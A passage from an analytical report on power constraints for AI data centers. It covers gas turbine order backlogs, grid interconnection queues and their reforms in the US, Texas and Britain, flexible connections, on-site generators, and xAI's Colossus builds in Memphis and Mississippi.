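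High prices may be part of the reason. The company expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. But its forecast of at least 130 GW by December implies it will sign contracts faster than it ships turbines.

### How long the order book takes to clear

The simplest estimate divides the amount under contract by annual output. In mid-2026 that gave:

116 GW / 20 GW per year = 5.8 years

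At that rate, GE Vernova would deliver the last turbine in spring 2032. But the company plans to produce more each year, so the wait should be shorter. The next table follows the 116 GW year by year, assuming that output stays at 20 GW through 2027 and that 2029 output is halfway between the 2028 and 2030 targets.

| Period | Output (GW) | Left at the end (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2026 | 10 | 106 |
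| 2027 | 20 | 86 |
| 2028 | 24 | 62 |
| 2029 | 27 | 35 |
| 2030 | 30 | 5 |
| January–February 2031 | 5 | 0 |

The expansion brings the date forward by more than a year, to early 2031, which fits Strazik's statement in July that the company was taking reservations for 2031. The calculation treats every gigawatt alike and ignores the delivery dates buyers chose, so this agreement is reassuring.

Even the starting rate of 20 GW a year is a little optimistic. GE Vernova shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, according to Jaffe, or 12 GW a year at that rate. One quarter is weak evidence, because shipments vary from quarter to quarter and the factories were still increasing production. But if output stayed at 12 GW a year, filling the same contracts would take almost ten years.

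Cancellations would shorten the wait. Some developers probably reserve turbines for several possible sites and expect to build on only one or two. The table shows when the contracts from mid-2026 would clear if developers cancelled various shares of the 63 GW of reservations.

| Case | Under contract (GW) | Cleared by | Years from mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output stays at 20 GW | 116 | Spring 2032 | 5.8 |
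| Planned expansion | 116 | Early 2031 | 4.7 |
| Expansion, a third of reservations dropped | 95 | Mid-2030 | 4.0 |
| Expansion, half dropped | 84.5 | Early 2030 | 3.6 |
| Expansion, all dropped | 53 | End of 2028 | 2.5 |

The last case is extreme, and a new buyer might not get the full benefit of any of them. A developer who gives up a 2030 slot frees a turbine in 2030, which doesn't help a buyer who wants one in 2028. Other customers may also take the slot first.

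New contracts lengthen the wait again. If GE Vernova has 130 GW under contract at the end of 2026, follows the same expansion plan and holds output at 30 GW in 2031, it will finish those turbines around December 2031. A buyer who joined the queue at the end of 2026 would wait about five years, slightly longer than one who joined mid-year, despite the larger factories and slower orders.

### Putting one buyer first

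Two 400 MW gas turbines for a 1 GW site total 0.8 GW, about 15 days of GE Vernova's output at 20 GW a year. If a government put this order first, other customers would wait around two weeks longer. If a large turbine takes 18 months to make, priority would cut the 4.7-year wait by more than three years.

Makers sell turbines as standard models, so a government could take over one that is nearly finished for another customer and skip most of the manufacturing time as well. This is rarely possible with custom-built transformers. The turbine has to match the local grid frequency, because large turbines drive their generators directly, at 3,600 revolutions a minute for the 60 Hz grid in the United States and 3,000 for the 50 Hz grids of China and Europe. A 60 Hz machine waiting in South Carolina could not be used at a plant on the Chinese grid.

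If a state didn't have to wait for a turbine, construction would determine when the plant could start running, so priority for turbine deliveries helps most when the state has already prepared the site and the gas supply.

A government can give such orders only to factories under its control. GE Vernova has a large turbine factory in Greenville, South Carolina, while Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi have their main factories in Germany and Japan. A state outside these countries would need export permission, which governments that objected to its withdrawal from the treaty could refuse, even for a turbine it had already paid for. China would therefore have to rely on its own turbine makers, coal plants or other sources for much of any new generation it needed quickly.

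### Why estimates of the wait differ

Estimates of the wait for a large gas turbine run from under three years to seven, and much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. GE Vernova's firm orders alone amount to 53 / 20 = 2.65 years of production, so an estimate that ignores reservations can be under three years. Including reservations gives 4.7 years if the expansion happens and 5.8 if it doesn't. An estimate near seven years is plausible for the whole project, since construction would add two years or more to a 4.7-year wait.

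The wait also depends on the buyer. A utility that reserved a slot in 2024 and signs its firm order today may report a short wait because it doesn't count the time since the reservation. A developer may buy a slot from a failed project or accept a manufacturer with fewer contracts. A buyer with no slot and no political help should probably plan on four and a half to five years before GE Vernova delivers, plus any remaining construction. The five-year figure depends on factories that don't yet produce 24 GW, let alone 30, and on reservations, some of which will surely lapse.

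A treaty's notice period would cover only a small part of that wait. As with transformers, though, a state could join the queue well before announcing its withdrawal, and it would not have to mention AI. About a fifth of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas equipment customers are data center operators, according to ServerNews, so an order from an ordinary utility would attract little attention.

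## Waiting for a grid connection

A new cluster can have its transformers and a source of electricity and still wait years for a grid connection. The most quoted American figure, about five years, is the wait for power stations that want to feed electricity into the grid. Large electricity users go through a different process, and the data on their waits are much poorer. A data center normally stays out of the power stations' queue, but that queue still delays it if the region can't serve more demand until new power stations open.

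### From application to energizing

In much of the United States, a regional grid operator balances supply and demand and plans the network, while local companies own the wires. PJM covers 13 states in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, and ERCOT covers most of Texas. Power station developers apply to the operator for a connection, while data center developers usually apply to the local company.

| Stage | Power station | Large user | Kind of work |
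|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Deposit, site details, proof of rights to the land | Deposit, expected demand by year | Paperwork |
| Power-flow study | Can the lines carry the extra output away? | Can the lines bring in the extra power? | Calculation |
| Fault and stability studies | Can circuit breakers still interrupt a short circuit? | Would sudden swings in demand disturb the voltage? | Calculation |
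| Cost allocation | Projects studied together share the cost of upgrades | User pays for its own link, and sometimes for wider upgrades | Paperwork |
| Agreement | Interconnection agreement | Service contract and financial guarantees | Paperwork |
| Construction | Substation, lines, breakers | Substation, lines, transformers | Physical work, plus permits |
| Energizing | Tests, then first output | Tests, then demand rises in steps | Physical work |

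The power-flow study is a computer model of how electricity would spread through the network. Engineers run it for the hours of highest demand and assume that any one line or transformer has failed, because the rest must carry the load without overheating. Suppose that three lines, each able to carry 600 MW, feed an area where demand peaks at 900 MW. With one line out of service, the other two can carry 1,200 MW, so the area has room for another 300 MW. A data center that wants 800 MW will need a new line. (Real lines rarely share the load so evenly, which is why engineers need the model.)

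Unlike most older factories, data centers can switch to batteries all at once when the voltage dips, which suddenly leaves the grid with far too much generation. About 1,500 MW of data center demand in northern Virginia disappeared this way in July 2024. Grid operators now want more detailed simulations that follow the current over thousandths of a second. SPP, the operator for the central United States, also limits large users to changes of 20 MW a minute unless it directs otherwise, so a 1 GW site would take 50 minutes to go from zero to full power.

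These studies needn't take long. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, suggests a limit of 60 to 90 days for a large user's studies. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the engineers to start and from repeating their work. If one project in a group withdraws, the others may need different upgrades and owe different amounts, so the engineers run the studies again. Higher bills can then make another project withdraw.

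### How long power stations wait

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, publishes the standard annual count of power stations in grid-connection queues. Its July 2026 edition reported 2,061 GW of generation and storage waiting at the end of 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. That was 10% less than a year earlier and below the peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. In 2025 the median time from application to a signed agreement was well over three years, and the median time to commercial operation was more than five years.

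More than half of the wait therefore seems to come before the agreement, when nearly all the work is studies and negotiation. The split is approximate because the two medians cover different projects. The years after the agreement aren't all spent on construction, since some developers are still looking for customers or finance.

The wait may be getting shorter. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that projects that began operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5. But most of these projects must have applied in about 2021, under rules that many operators have since replaced. It will be several years before this measure shows how long projects that apply today have to wait.

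Most capacity that enters the queue is never built. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn. If 13% of today's queue were built, it would add about 270 GW. Even a signed agreement is weak evidence that a project will go ahead, because over 40% of projects withdraw after signing one.

### How long large users wait

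PJM has no comparable list of data centers. Utilities report the large users they expect, and PJM adjusts its demand forecast accordingly (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests*, 2026). The local transmission company studies each connection and puts any new lines it needs into a local plan, and PJM checks that the plan doesn't harm the wider network. Where several data centers together overload the regional grid, PJM plans larger lines itself, which can take much longer. PJM expected peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centers.

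Texas keeps a list of large electricity users asking to connect to its grid. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* puts the total at 63 GW at the end of 2024 and 226 GW in November 2025. It was about 410 GW in late March 2026, and data centers made up 87% of it, according to ERCOT (2026). By late May it had reached 438 GW, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. That is about five times the Texas grid's record demand, set in 2023.

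Much of the jump in March came from 137 new submissions that ERCOT added to its count, totaling about 140 GW, according to LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial tracker. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) traces the increase to a batch of requests from one utility, Oncor. That month, large users with approval to energize totaled 9.0 GW, and ERCOT had observed 3.9 GW in operation.

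In Britain, contracted demand in the connection queue rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to the energy regulator, Ofgem. Britain's peak demand is about 45 GW. In Ireland, the grid operator EirGrid has for several years told developers not to expect new data center connections around Dublin before about 2028, because the city's network is full. Even if a government approved every Dublin application, it would still have to wait for new lines and substations.

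These totals don't show how many years a project will wait. ERCOT would need a very long time to clear a 438 GW queue if it had to build for all of it, but a project with land and money may wait only a few years. Some projects reach the front because developers ahead of them withdraw.

### Why so many requests are speculative

A company that wants a single 1 GW campus has good reason to apply in several places, because it doesn't know which utility will connect it first. If it applies to five, the queues grow by 5 GW, and at least four of the requests will be dropped. Other applicants have no customer yet and hope to secure land and a place in the queue, then sell both to a company that needs power. Applying costs little compared with the value of an early connection, which encourages both practices.

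FERC's June order lists the problems that utilities, companies and consumer groups attribute to these requests. Engineers spend time on projects that nobody will build, and studies of real projects assume nearby projects that may never be built. Grid companies may also build lines for demand that doesn't appear, leaving other customers to pay for them.

Forecasts can change quickly when utilities examine the requests more closely. PJM planned to buy 6,800 MW of new generating capacity to cover an expected shortage. *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that after utilities lowered their large-user forecasts, analysts at the bank Jefferies thought the purchase could be as small as 630 MW. Some of the demand removed from the forecasts may be real but delayed to a later year.

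A government building its own cluster would know that its connection request was genuine and could tell the grid company to study it at once. This would help more in a crowded American queue than in a country where few speculators apply.

### American reforms for power stations

American grid operators generally used to study proposed power stations one at a time, in the order developers applied. FERC's Order 2023 replaced this with group studies on a "first-ready, first-served" basis. Developers must show that they control the land, put down larger deposits and pay penalties for many late withdrawals. Grid companies can also owe penalties if they miss their deadlines.

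The standard timetable allows 45 days for applications, 60 days for discussions with developers, 150 days for the group study and up to 180 days for detailed engineering. The total is up to 435 days, or about 14 months. Repeating the group study adds another 150 days, bringing the total to about 19 months before the final negotiations. Both totals are well below the recent median of over three years, but the timetable will hold only if companies keep to the deadlines and projects don't keep withdrawing. The order does not speed up construction after the agreement.

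The reforms took effect in most regions in 2024, and Berkeley Lab says it is too early to know their full effect. Over 750 GW of requests left the queues in 2025, but Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* attributes the heavy withdrawals late in the year partly to changes in federal tax law. Two regions also had large groups of projects that reached a deadline to commit money or leave. The reforms were intended to cause withdrawals of this kind, but the tax changes would have led projects to withdraw even without the reforms.

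PJM has its own version of the new process, and 715 projects totaling 201.5 GW qualified for its first study cycle in August 2026, according to Power Magazine. It also has a temporary fast track, open to ten projects a year for two years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). Each project must provide at least 250 MW and be able to start within three years. That is few places for a region of this size, though a government with a single urgent project would need only one.

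### American reforms for large users

In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked FERC to consider common rules for users above 20 MW (proceeding RM26-4). One suggestion on FERC's page for the proceeding is to finish studies within 60 days for users that agree to reduce demand when the grid needs it. States regulate retail electricity sales and data center siting, so FERC's authority covers only part of the process.

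On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered regional grid operators to defend their existing rules or propose new ones, rather than setting a single national rule. *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Willkie, says this type of proceeding has produced workable terms while limiting exposure to litigation. For PJM, FERC suggested a 50 MW threshold and nonrefundable application fees. Applicants would make larger commitments as the studies advance and disclose any similar pending requests.

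The order to PJM also asks it to consider equipment that increases the capacity of existing lines. Better conductors can carry more current on the same towers, and sensors can show when wind is cooling a line enough for it to carry extra power. Suppliers told FERC that these technologies can often add capacity within one to three years. They shorten the physical work, which most of the other reforms don't address.

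PJM answered on November 16 with a plan to study power stations and large users together. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026), PJM would cut the projected time from two years to one and ask for financial commitments earlier. A year is at least four times the 60 to 90 days FERC suggested, although PJM's process covers more than the study of one user.

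Miller (2026), writing for a group of large corporate energy buyers, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the plan's combined queue would slow connections for both generators and customers. The worry is reasonable, because a data center that withdraws from a joint study could change the results for nearby power stations and other users. But a joint study can also show that a new power station beside a data center removes the need for a line that either would need alone. The plan was still a proposal at the start of December 2026.

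Texas runs a largely separate grid and makes its own rules. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, sets standards for users of 75 MW or more, which include paying a study fee of at least $100,000 and disclosing duplicate requests elsewhere in the state. In June 2026 the state's utility commission approved a system in which ERCOT, the grid operator, studies large users in batches and divides the available grid capacity among them. ERCOT (2026) describes itself as the first American operator to do this for large users. Projects that have completed earlier studies and meet certain criteria count as existing demand in the first batch, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026).

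Studying connection requests in batches should reduce repeat studies, since one calculation covers neighboring projects that would otherwise keep invalidating each other's results. But it doesn't add capacity to the lines. If the projects in a batch request 20 GW and the network can carry 5 GW, most of the applicants will still wait for construction or receive less than they wanted.

### Britain's reordered queue

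Britain's queue had grown to more than 700 GW of mainly generation and storage projects, many times what the country needs. In 2025 Ofgem approved a change under which the National Energy System Operator (NESO) gives priority to projects that are ready to build and fit the government's plan for the power system, instead of relying mainly on application dates. NESO announced in December 2025 that 283 GW of generation and storage had kept or gained a place, with 132 GW due by 2030 and the rest by 2035.

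The British reform goes further than Order 2023, because a project with land and money can still lose its place in the queue if the plan includes less of its technology. The reform helps the chosen projects by removing others ahead of them and lets grid companies plan lines for a more realistic set of power stations, though NESO still has to get those lines built.

The test of national need has done less to control demand from data centers, because the government's plan sets target quantities for generation and storage but not for large users. Ofgem began considering stricter requirements for large users to join the queue in early 2026. A government that wanted to favor AI data centers could reorder the queue for them, using the same power that Britain used for wind farms and batteries.

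### Why accepting cuts can bring a connection forward

Grid companies normally promise a new user its full supply even at peak demand with a major line out of service. A user that doesn't need this promise can use capacity that sits idle most of the time. In the earlier example, three 600 MW lines could carry 1,800 MW when all were working, and the area's existing demand peaked at 900 MW. Adding an 800 MW data center would bring the peak to 1,700 MW, which is within that limit. If one line failed at peak demand, the other two could carry only 1,200 MW, so the data center would have to cut its use quickly to 300 MW. It could connect before anyone built a fourth line, as long as the grid company trusted it to make that cut.

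A region may also be short of generating capacity for only a few dozen hours a year, usually in extreme heat or cold. A data center that reduces its demand in those hours doesn't have to wait for a new power station.

SPP introduced a service on this principle, which FERC approved on June 5, 2026. For up to seven years, a large user can receive power when the grid has it to spare, while waiting for new generation or lines. But on October 9 FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for large users, including a proposed interim service (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The commission objected that the plan for cutting supply to users without matching new generation intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. PJM filed another proposal for new large-user services in November.

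### The Duke University estimate

In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) estimated how much new demand the American grid could serve if the new users accepted small cuts in their power use. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing areas (regions in which an operator matches supply to demand) that together cover about 95% of the country's peak demand. They assumed that each area could serve as much demand in any hour as it had at its highest past peak for that season.

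They then added a constant new load, L, to every hour. In any hour t when existing demand, Dₜ, plus the new load exceeded the seasonal peak, P, the new users had to give up the excess. The share of the new users' annual energy that they lost was:

share = Σ max(0, Dₜ + L − P) / (8,760 × L)

The sum runs over the 8,760 hours of a year. Norris and colleagues raised L until the average annual share reached a chosen limit.

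| Limit on energy lost | New demand, all areas (GW) | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 177 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 126 | 366 | 2.5 |

A limit of 0.25% is equivalent to losing all power for 22 hours a year. Since the cuts were spread over about 85 hours, they removed only about a quarter of the new load on average. This would make room for 76 GW, about 10% of the country's peak demand.

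The estimate is of little use for judging whether a particular site can connect. It assumes that electricity can flow anywhere within each area, but a data center behind an overloaded line would get no benefit from spare power on the far side. It also assumes that the generators that met the highest peak are available at other times in the same season, although some are under repair and wind and solar output varies. The authors call this a first estimate and say that it doesn't replace detailed studies of the network.

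With a limit of 0.5%, PJM's share of the national total was 18 GW, while PJM expects 30 GW of data center growth by 2030. That much flexibility would help a good deal, but it wouldn't meet all the demand in the region where many developers most want to build.

In a 2025 study, the software companies Camus Energy and encoord and Princeton University's ZERO Lab modeled the transmission network around six possible data center sites in PJM. They found that data centers could reach full operation three to five years sooner if they accepted flexible connections, which allow their grid power to be cut at times, and also arranged their own generating capacity or other resources. The result depends on both measures, so it doesn't show that accepting cuts alone would save three years.

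Data centers can also slow their computing work, at least on a small scale. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, tested software on a cluster of 256 chips in Phoenix, Arizona. The software cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours while keeping the most important jobs within their performance targets. A 25% cut is roughly the average in the Duke estimate. But a 256-chip test with a mix of jobs doesn't prove that a 1 GW cluster training a single model can do the same.

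A state in a hurry would probably accept the lost computing time. Even if all 22 hours fell within a five-month training run, the run would finish about a day late, plus whatever time engineers needed to restart it. A few hours' warning would let them save the model's progress first. The state could instead cut power to other users, which would keep the cluster running but make it obvious to people living nearby that the cluster took priority.

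### What an order could remove

The table gives rough waits, in months, for a large American site that needs its own substation and a short new line. The first row uses the two years that PJM's studies now take. The third uses the average American wait for a large transformer, 29.5 months, which also covers permits and construction because they can proceed during that time. The other figures are estimates, and the table assumes that the buyer orders the transformer only after signing the agreement.

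| Stage | Ordinary wait | An order could remove | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application and studies | 24 | 21 | 3 |
| Cost allocation and agreement | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Equipment, permits and construction | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Testing and energizing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 42 | 18 |

A government order could cut this wait by about 70%, but only if it applied to the transformer factory and the permitting offices as well as the grid company. If it covered only the studies and the agreement, the site would still wait 36 months. A private buyer can also save some time by ordering a transformer while the studies are under way, so a government order would save less than 42 months compared with a well-prepared company.

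The wait depends most on how much new line must be built. If the site needed a long high-voltage line that took three years to construct, the physical work would take about 42 months, even with immediate permits and every crew available. A flexible connection could let the cluster start before that line was finished if the existing lines had enough spare capacity in most hours.

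## On-site power and reused grid connections

While the grid company finishes a new connection, a developer can generate its own electricity, or it can avoid the wait by buying a site that is already connected. American builders do both. The fastest of them, xAI, had 100,000 chips running in Memphis, Tennessee, a little over four months after work began, but the building and the generators already existed at the start.

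How much time a builder can save depends on the local wait. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) lists reported waits for new data centers of one to three years in the United States as a whole, up to seven in northern Virginia and up to ten in the Netherlands.

### Generators that arrive sooner

Bridge power usually comes from dozens or hundreds of small generators that burn natural gas. They are easier to get than heavy-duty turbines, which GE Vernova now offers for delivery in 2031. Many fit on trucks, and the site loses little of its power if one fails.

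An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted to turn a generator. Some suppliers start with the cores of retired aircraft engines, according to Data Center Frontier's *Aeroderivative Turbines Move to the Center of AI Data Center Power Strategy*. Industrial turbines are similar in size but are designed for use on the ground, with lower gas temperatures and simpler parts. Piston engines burn gas in cylinders, like a car engine. In a solid-oxide fuel cell, oxygen passes through a hot ceramic layer and reacts with the fuel to produce a current without a flame.

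Most of the sizes and delivery times in the table come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). The delivery time for fuel cells comes from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and the efficiencies are typical values for new machines at full load.

| Generator | One unit (MW) | Delivery (months) | Installation | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 | 18–36, small models from 12 | 2–4 weeks | 36–41% |
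| Industrial turbine | 5–50 | 12–36, used ones under 12 | Weeks, if truck-mounted | 33–40% |
| High-speed piston engine | 3–5 | 15–24 | Weeks, if truck-mounted | 42–46% |
| Medium-speed piston engine | 7–20 | 15–24 | Up to 10 months | 45–50% |
| Fuel cell | About 0.3 | 3–4 | Weeks | 50–60% |

Other estimates are close to these. Power Systems Design, a trade magazine, gives 18 to 24 months for piston engines. The newsletter article *How AI Data Centers Are Driving a $42 Billion Onsite Generation Boom* gives 12 to 24 months for engines and 90 days for fuel cells.

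Fuel cells can be delivered quickly, but they cost considerably more than the other machines, and the short delivery time may hold only for modest orders. Google plans to install 900 MW of them in Wyoming, which would take about 3,000 units.

Most large on-site plants need batteries because the chips in a training run start and pause together, so demand can change faster than an engine or turbine can follow. A battery responds in a fraction of a second. A Tesla Megapack delivers 1 to 2 MW for a few hours and returns roughly 90% of the energy put into it. Batteries don't seem to delay builders much. At its second Memphis site, xAI had connected a battery facility about six months after it began clearing land.

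Turbines are the hardest of these machines to get. They need the same kind of cast blades as the heavy-duty models, and Pandey and colleagues note that China controls exports of yttrium, one of the metals involved. Piston engines run cooler and are made mostly of ordinary iron, steel and aluminum, so many more factories can make them. Some developers have gone to unlikely suppliers. Crusoe, which is building the Abilene site for OpenAI, ordered 1.2 GW of turbines from Boom Supersonic, which is developing an airliner and, according to Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, had never sold a power generation product.

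### From an order to a running plant

*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 GW of firm orders for on-site generators at AI data centers, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. It forecasts that such plants will power only about 3 GW of American IT capacity by the end of the year. Most of the orders are too recent to have produced running plants, but the paper also lists six hurdles between an order and first power: financing, permits, fuel, equipment, workers, and keeping voltage and frequency steady without a grid.

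Equipment needs differ with the type of project. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) covers projects that draw on the grid, projects with generators on the customer's side of the electricity meter, and off-grid projects, for which RAND reserves the term "bridge power". It identifies the critical electrical equipment for AI data centers and the weak points in its supply, and assesses how these affect the American grid's ability to meet AI demand by 2030. RAND finds that more than half of North America faces a substantial risk of energy shortfalls within five to ten years.

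A site that draws on the high-voltage grid needs large power transformers, which take American buyers more than two years to get. A site with its own generators can sometimes do without them, because the generators produce electricity at medium voltage and the builder can send it directly to the computer halls if they are close enough. The site still needs switchgear and hundreds of small transformers, which take less than a year to get.

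An off-grid site also needs spare generators. In September 2026, OpenAI was about to open an off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of IT capacity and over 500 piston engines of 4.25 MW each. Together, the engines can supply at least 2,125 MW. If the whole site draws 1.3 times its IT power, a ratio that Epoch AI uses for large data centers, it needs 1,820 MW and has about 300 MW to spare. If each engine needs a minor service every 2,000 hours, staff will do about six a day.

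Some off-grid projects plan for 99% availability, or about 88 hours a year without full power. The American grid averages 99.93%, or six hours. A cloud company would struggle to justify 88 hours to its customers, but a government training one model could save its progress regularly and lose only a few days a year.

Permits slow American projects, but a government that wanted the cluster badly enough would not allow as much delay. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides needs a full federal review, with air modeling and public comment. By rough calculation, 1 GW of small turbines running all year would emit over 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, or about 300 tons with catalysts in the exhaust. Pandey and colleagues say air permits can take a year or more even in Texas. Permitting delays led Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico and a Nebius site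 in New Jersey to switch to fuel cells, which pollute less.

Developers accept all this because a running cluster earns far more than the power plant costs. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a plant for 1 GW of IT power costs about $5 billion and that a gigawatt can earn $100 billion a year from selling access to models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that companies rent out the chips instead, which would bring in about $24 billion a year. Even at the lower figure, about eleven weeks of revenue would pay for the plant.

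The grid still serves most American data centers, but Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues expect that by 2028 on-site power will supply more than half of the capacity that opens each year (*US Grid Constraints*, 2026).

### Buying a site that already has power

A factory, smelter or cryptocurrency mine has a substation, power lines and an agreement to draw a certain amount of power. A developer that buys or leases the site may be able to use all of these. It can then skip the studies and most of the construction, as long as it stays within the old limit and the grid company agrees to the change of use.

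Bitcoin mines are well suited to conversion into AI data centers because some already draw hundreds of megawatts. In June 2024 the mining company Core Scientific announced that it would refit 200 MW of its sites for the AI cloud company CoreWeave, with operation planned for the first half of 2025, roughly a year later. Mines are often simple sheds with fans, so the refit includes new cooling, backup power and much of the wiring, but it doesn't require a new grid connection.

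A developer can also build beside an existing power station. In May 2026, Texas regulators approved such an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. As a condition, the data center must cut its demand or switch to backup within 30 minutes of an order from ERCOT, and the plant must return its full output to the grid. Without this condition, the data center would take power that other customers relied on.

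*Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* (Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues, 2025) says that using existing assets is the most practical near-term way for the United States to sustain or add generating capacity, because permits and supply chains hold back new construction before 2030. But few existing electricity users have a connection large enough for a gigawatt cluster. A builder who needs that much power would have to combine an old connection with on-site power or spread the chips over several sites.

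### Colossus 1

xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its first cluster in a former factory of the appliance maker Electrolux. The dates and IT power below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, which relies on satellite images, permits and company statements. The details of the power supply come from Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*.

| Date | Event | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| April 24, 2024 | Work begins at the empty factory | 0 |
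| June 2024 | Truck-mounted generators arrive | 0 |
| August 11, 2024 | First 25,000 H100-equivalents run | 35 |
| September 2, 2024 | 100,000 run | 139 |
| February 17, 2025 | 200,000 run | 278 |
| May 2025 | Grid supplies 150 MW, and xAI has asked for 150 more | 278 |
| July 22, 2025 | 276,000 run | 340 |
| February 2026 | Last new substation looks complete | 340 |

By these dates, xAI took 131 days to get 100,000 H100s running, close to the 122 days it reported. Utilities had told the company that grid power would take years, so it brought in 34 truck-mounted engine sets from the energy company VoltaGrid and rented 16 MW turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure. This let it avoid the queue for new machines. Aerial photographs showed 35 turbines on the site at the peak, and the county later issued a permit for 15.

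xAI also built its own substations. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a newsletter article, reports that it paid $24 million each for two of them and cut the utility's construction time of 12 to 18 months to 97 days. No factory could design and make a large transformer in 97 days, so xAI probably found units that somebody had already built or ordered.

The on-site generators let the first cluster start about eight months earlier at most, because by May 2025 the grid was supplying 150 MW, roughly what the first 100,000 chips needed. They saved more time for the larger cluster, because the last substation wasn't ready until 22 months after work began. The site's 300 MW of grid power still doesn't cover its whole demand, and 12 turbines with 198 MW of capacity remain.

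When work on Colossus 1 began, xAI already had a building with a roof, a large gas supply nearby and suppliers with generators to rent. Epoch AI normally assumes that a new data center takes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, which covers the interior work, the racks and the network. Colossus 1 took 131 days to reach 100,000 chips, only slightly quicker than an ordinary site at the same stage, though few ordinary sites install that many chips at once. Its schedule is good evidence of how fast a builder can fit out a cluster when power is available, but not of how fast anyone can make turbines or transformers.

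A state that had kept its chips could match this if it also had an empty building and access to generators. It could arrange both before leaving a treaty, as it could with transformers and turbines.

### Colossus 2

For Colossus 2, its second site in Memphis, xAI bought a warehouse of about a million square feet, built in 2023, and later added another across the state line in Mississippi. In July 2025 it also bought the site of a former Duke Energy power station in Southaven, Mississippi. The old station's high-voltage lines are still there, but Colossus 2 had no utility power as of May 2026. Turbines at Southaven supply all its power over medium-voltage lines, so xAI mostly reused land and buildings. In the next table, the IT power comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and the turbine counts, from roughly the same time, come from Cleanview.

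| Date | IT power (MW) | Turbines at Southaven |
|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | 0 | None |
| Summer 2025 | 0 | 18 |
| October 19, 2025 | 239 | 27 by late 2025 (495 MW) |
| April 6, 2026 | 490 | 46 |
| June 15, 2026 | 946 | 59 in mid-May (1.3 GW) |
| February 2027, projected | 1,531 | |

Colossus 2's first 239 MW took almost eight months, nearly twice as long as the company's whole first cluster took in 2024, though it again started with an existing building. The next 700 MW took another eight months. Colossus 2 was still at 946 MW in September 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still described it as the world's largest in November.

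In January 2026 Elon Musk, who controls xAI, announced that its Colossus 2 site had reached 1 GW. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI found cooling for only about 350 MW. Epoch AI's cooling model can be wrong by a factor of two, but its estimates for this site agree well with the figures in SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing.

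A competitor would have trouble repeating this, because there are few rental turbines. xAI's contracts cover about 1,140 MW, or 67% of Solaris's order book. In April 2026 SpaceX also agreed to buy mobile turbines for around $2 billion. A national program could requisition machines that companies already use for other purposes, but only once.

The Southaven plant also depends on a disputed reading of the law. Opposition to more turbines was growing in Memphis, and Mississippi was more welcoming. Mississippi regulators let xAI run the turbines for up to a year without an air permit because turbines on trailers counted as temporary, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines, but xAI had installed none of them by mid-May.

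In April the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued with the help of environmental lawyers, who argue that the trailer turbines are stationary under federal law. In May it asked for an emergency order to shut them down, and xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. In October the judge, Debra Brown, refused the federal government's request to dismiss the suit, according to Planetizen's *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that on October 30 she also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss and found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan. The ruling let the case proceed because the NAACP has legal standing, Ireland (2026) wrote in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*.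 The court had not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

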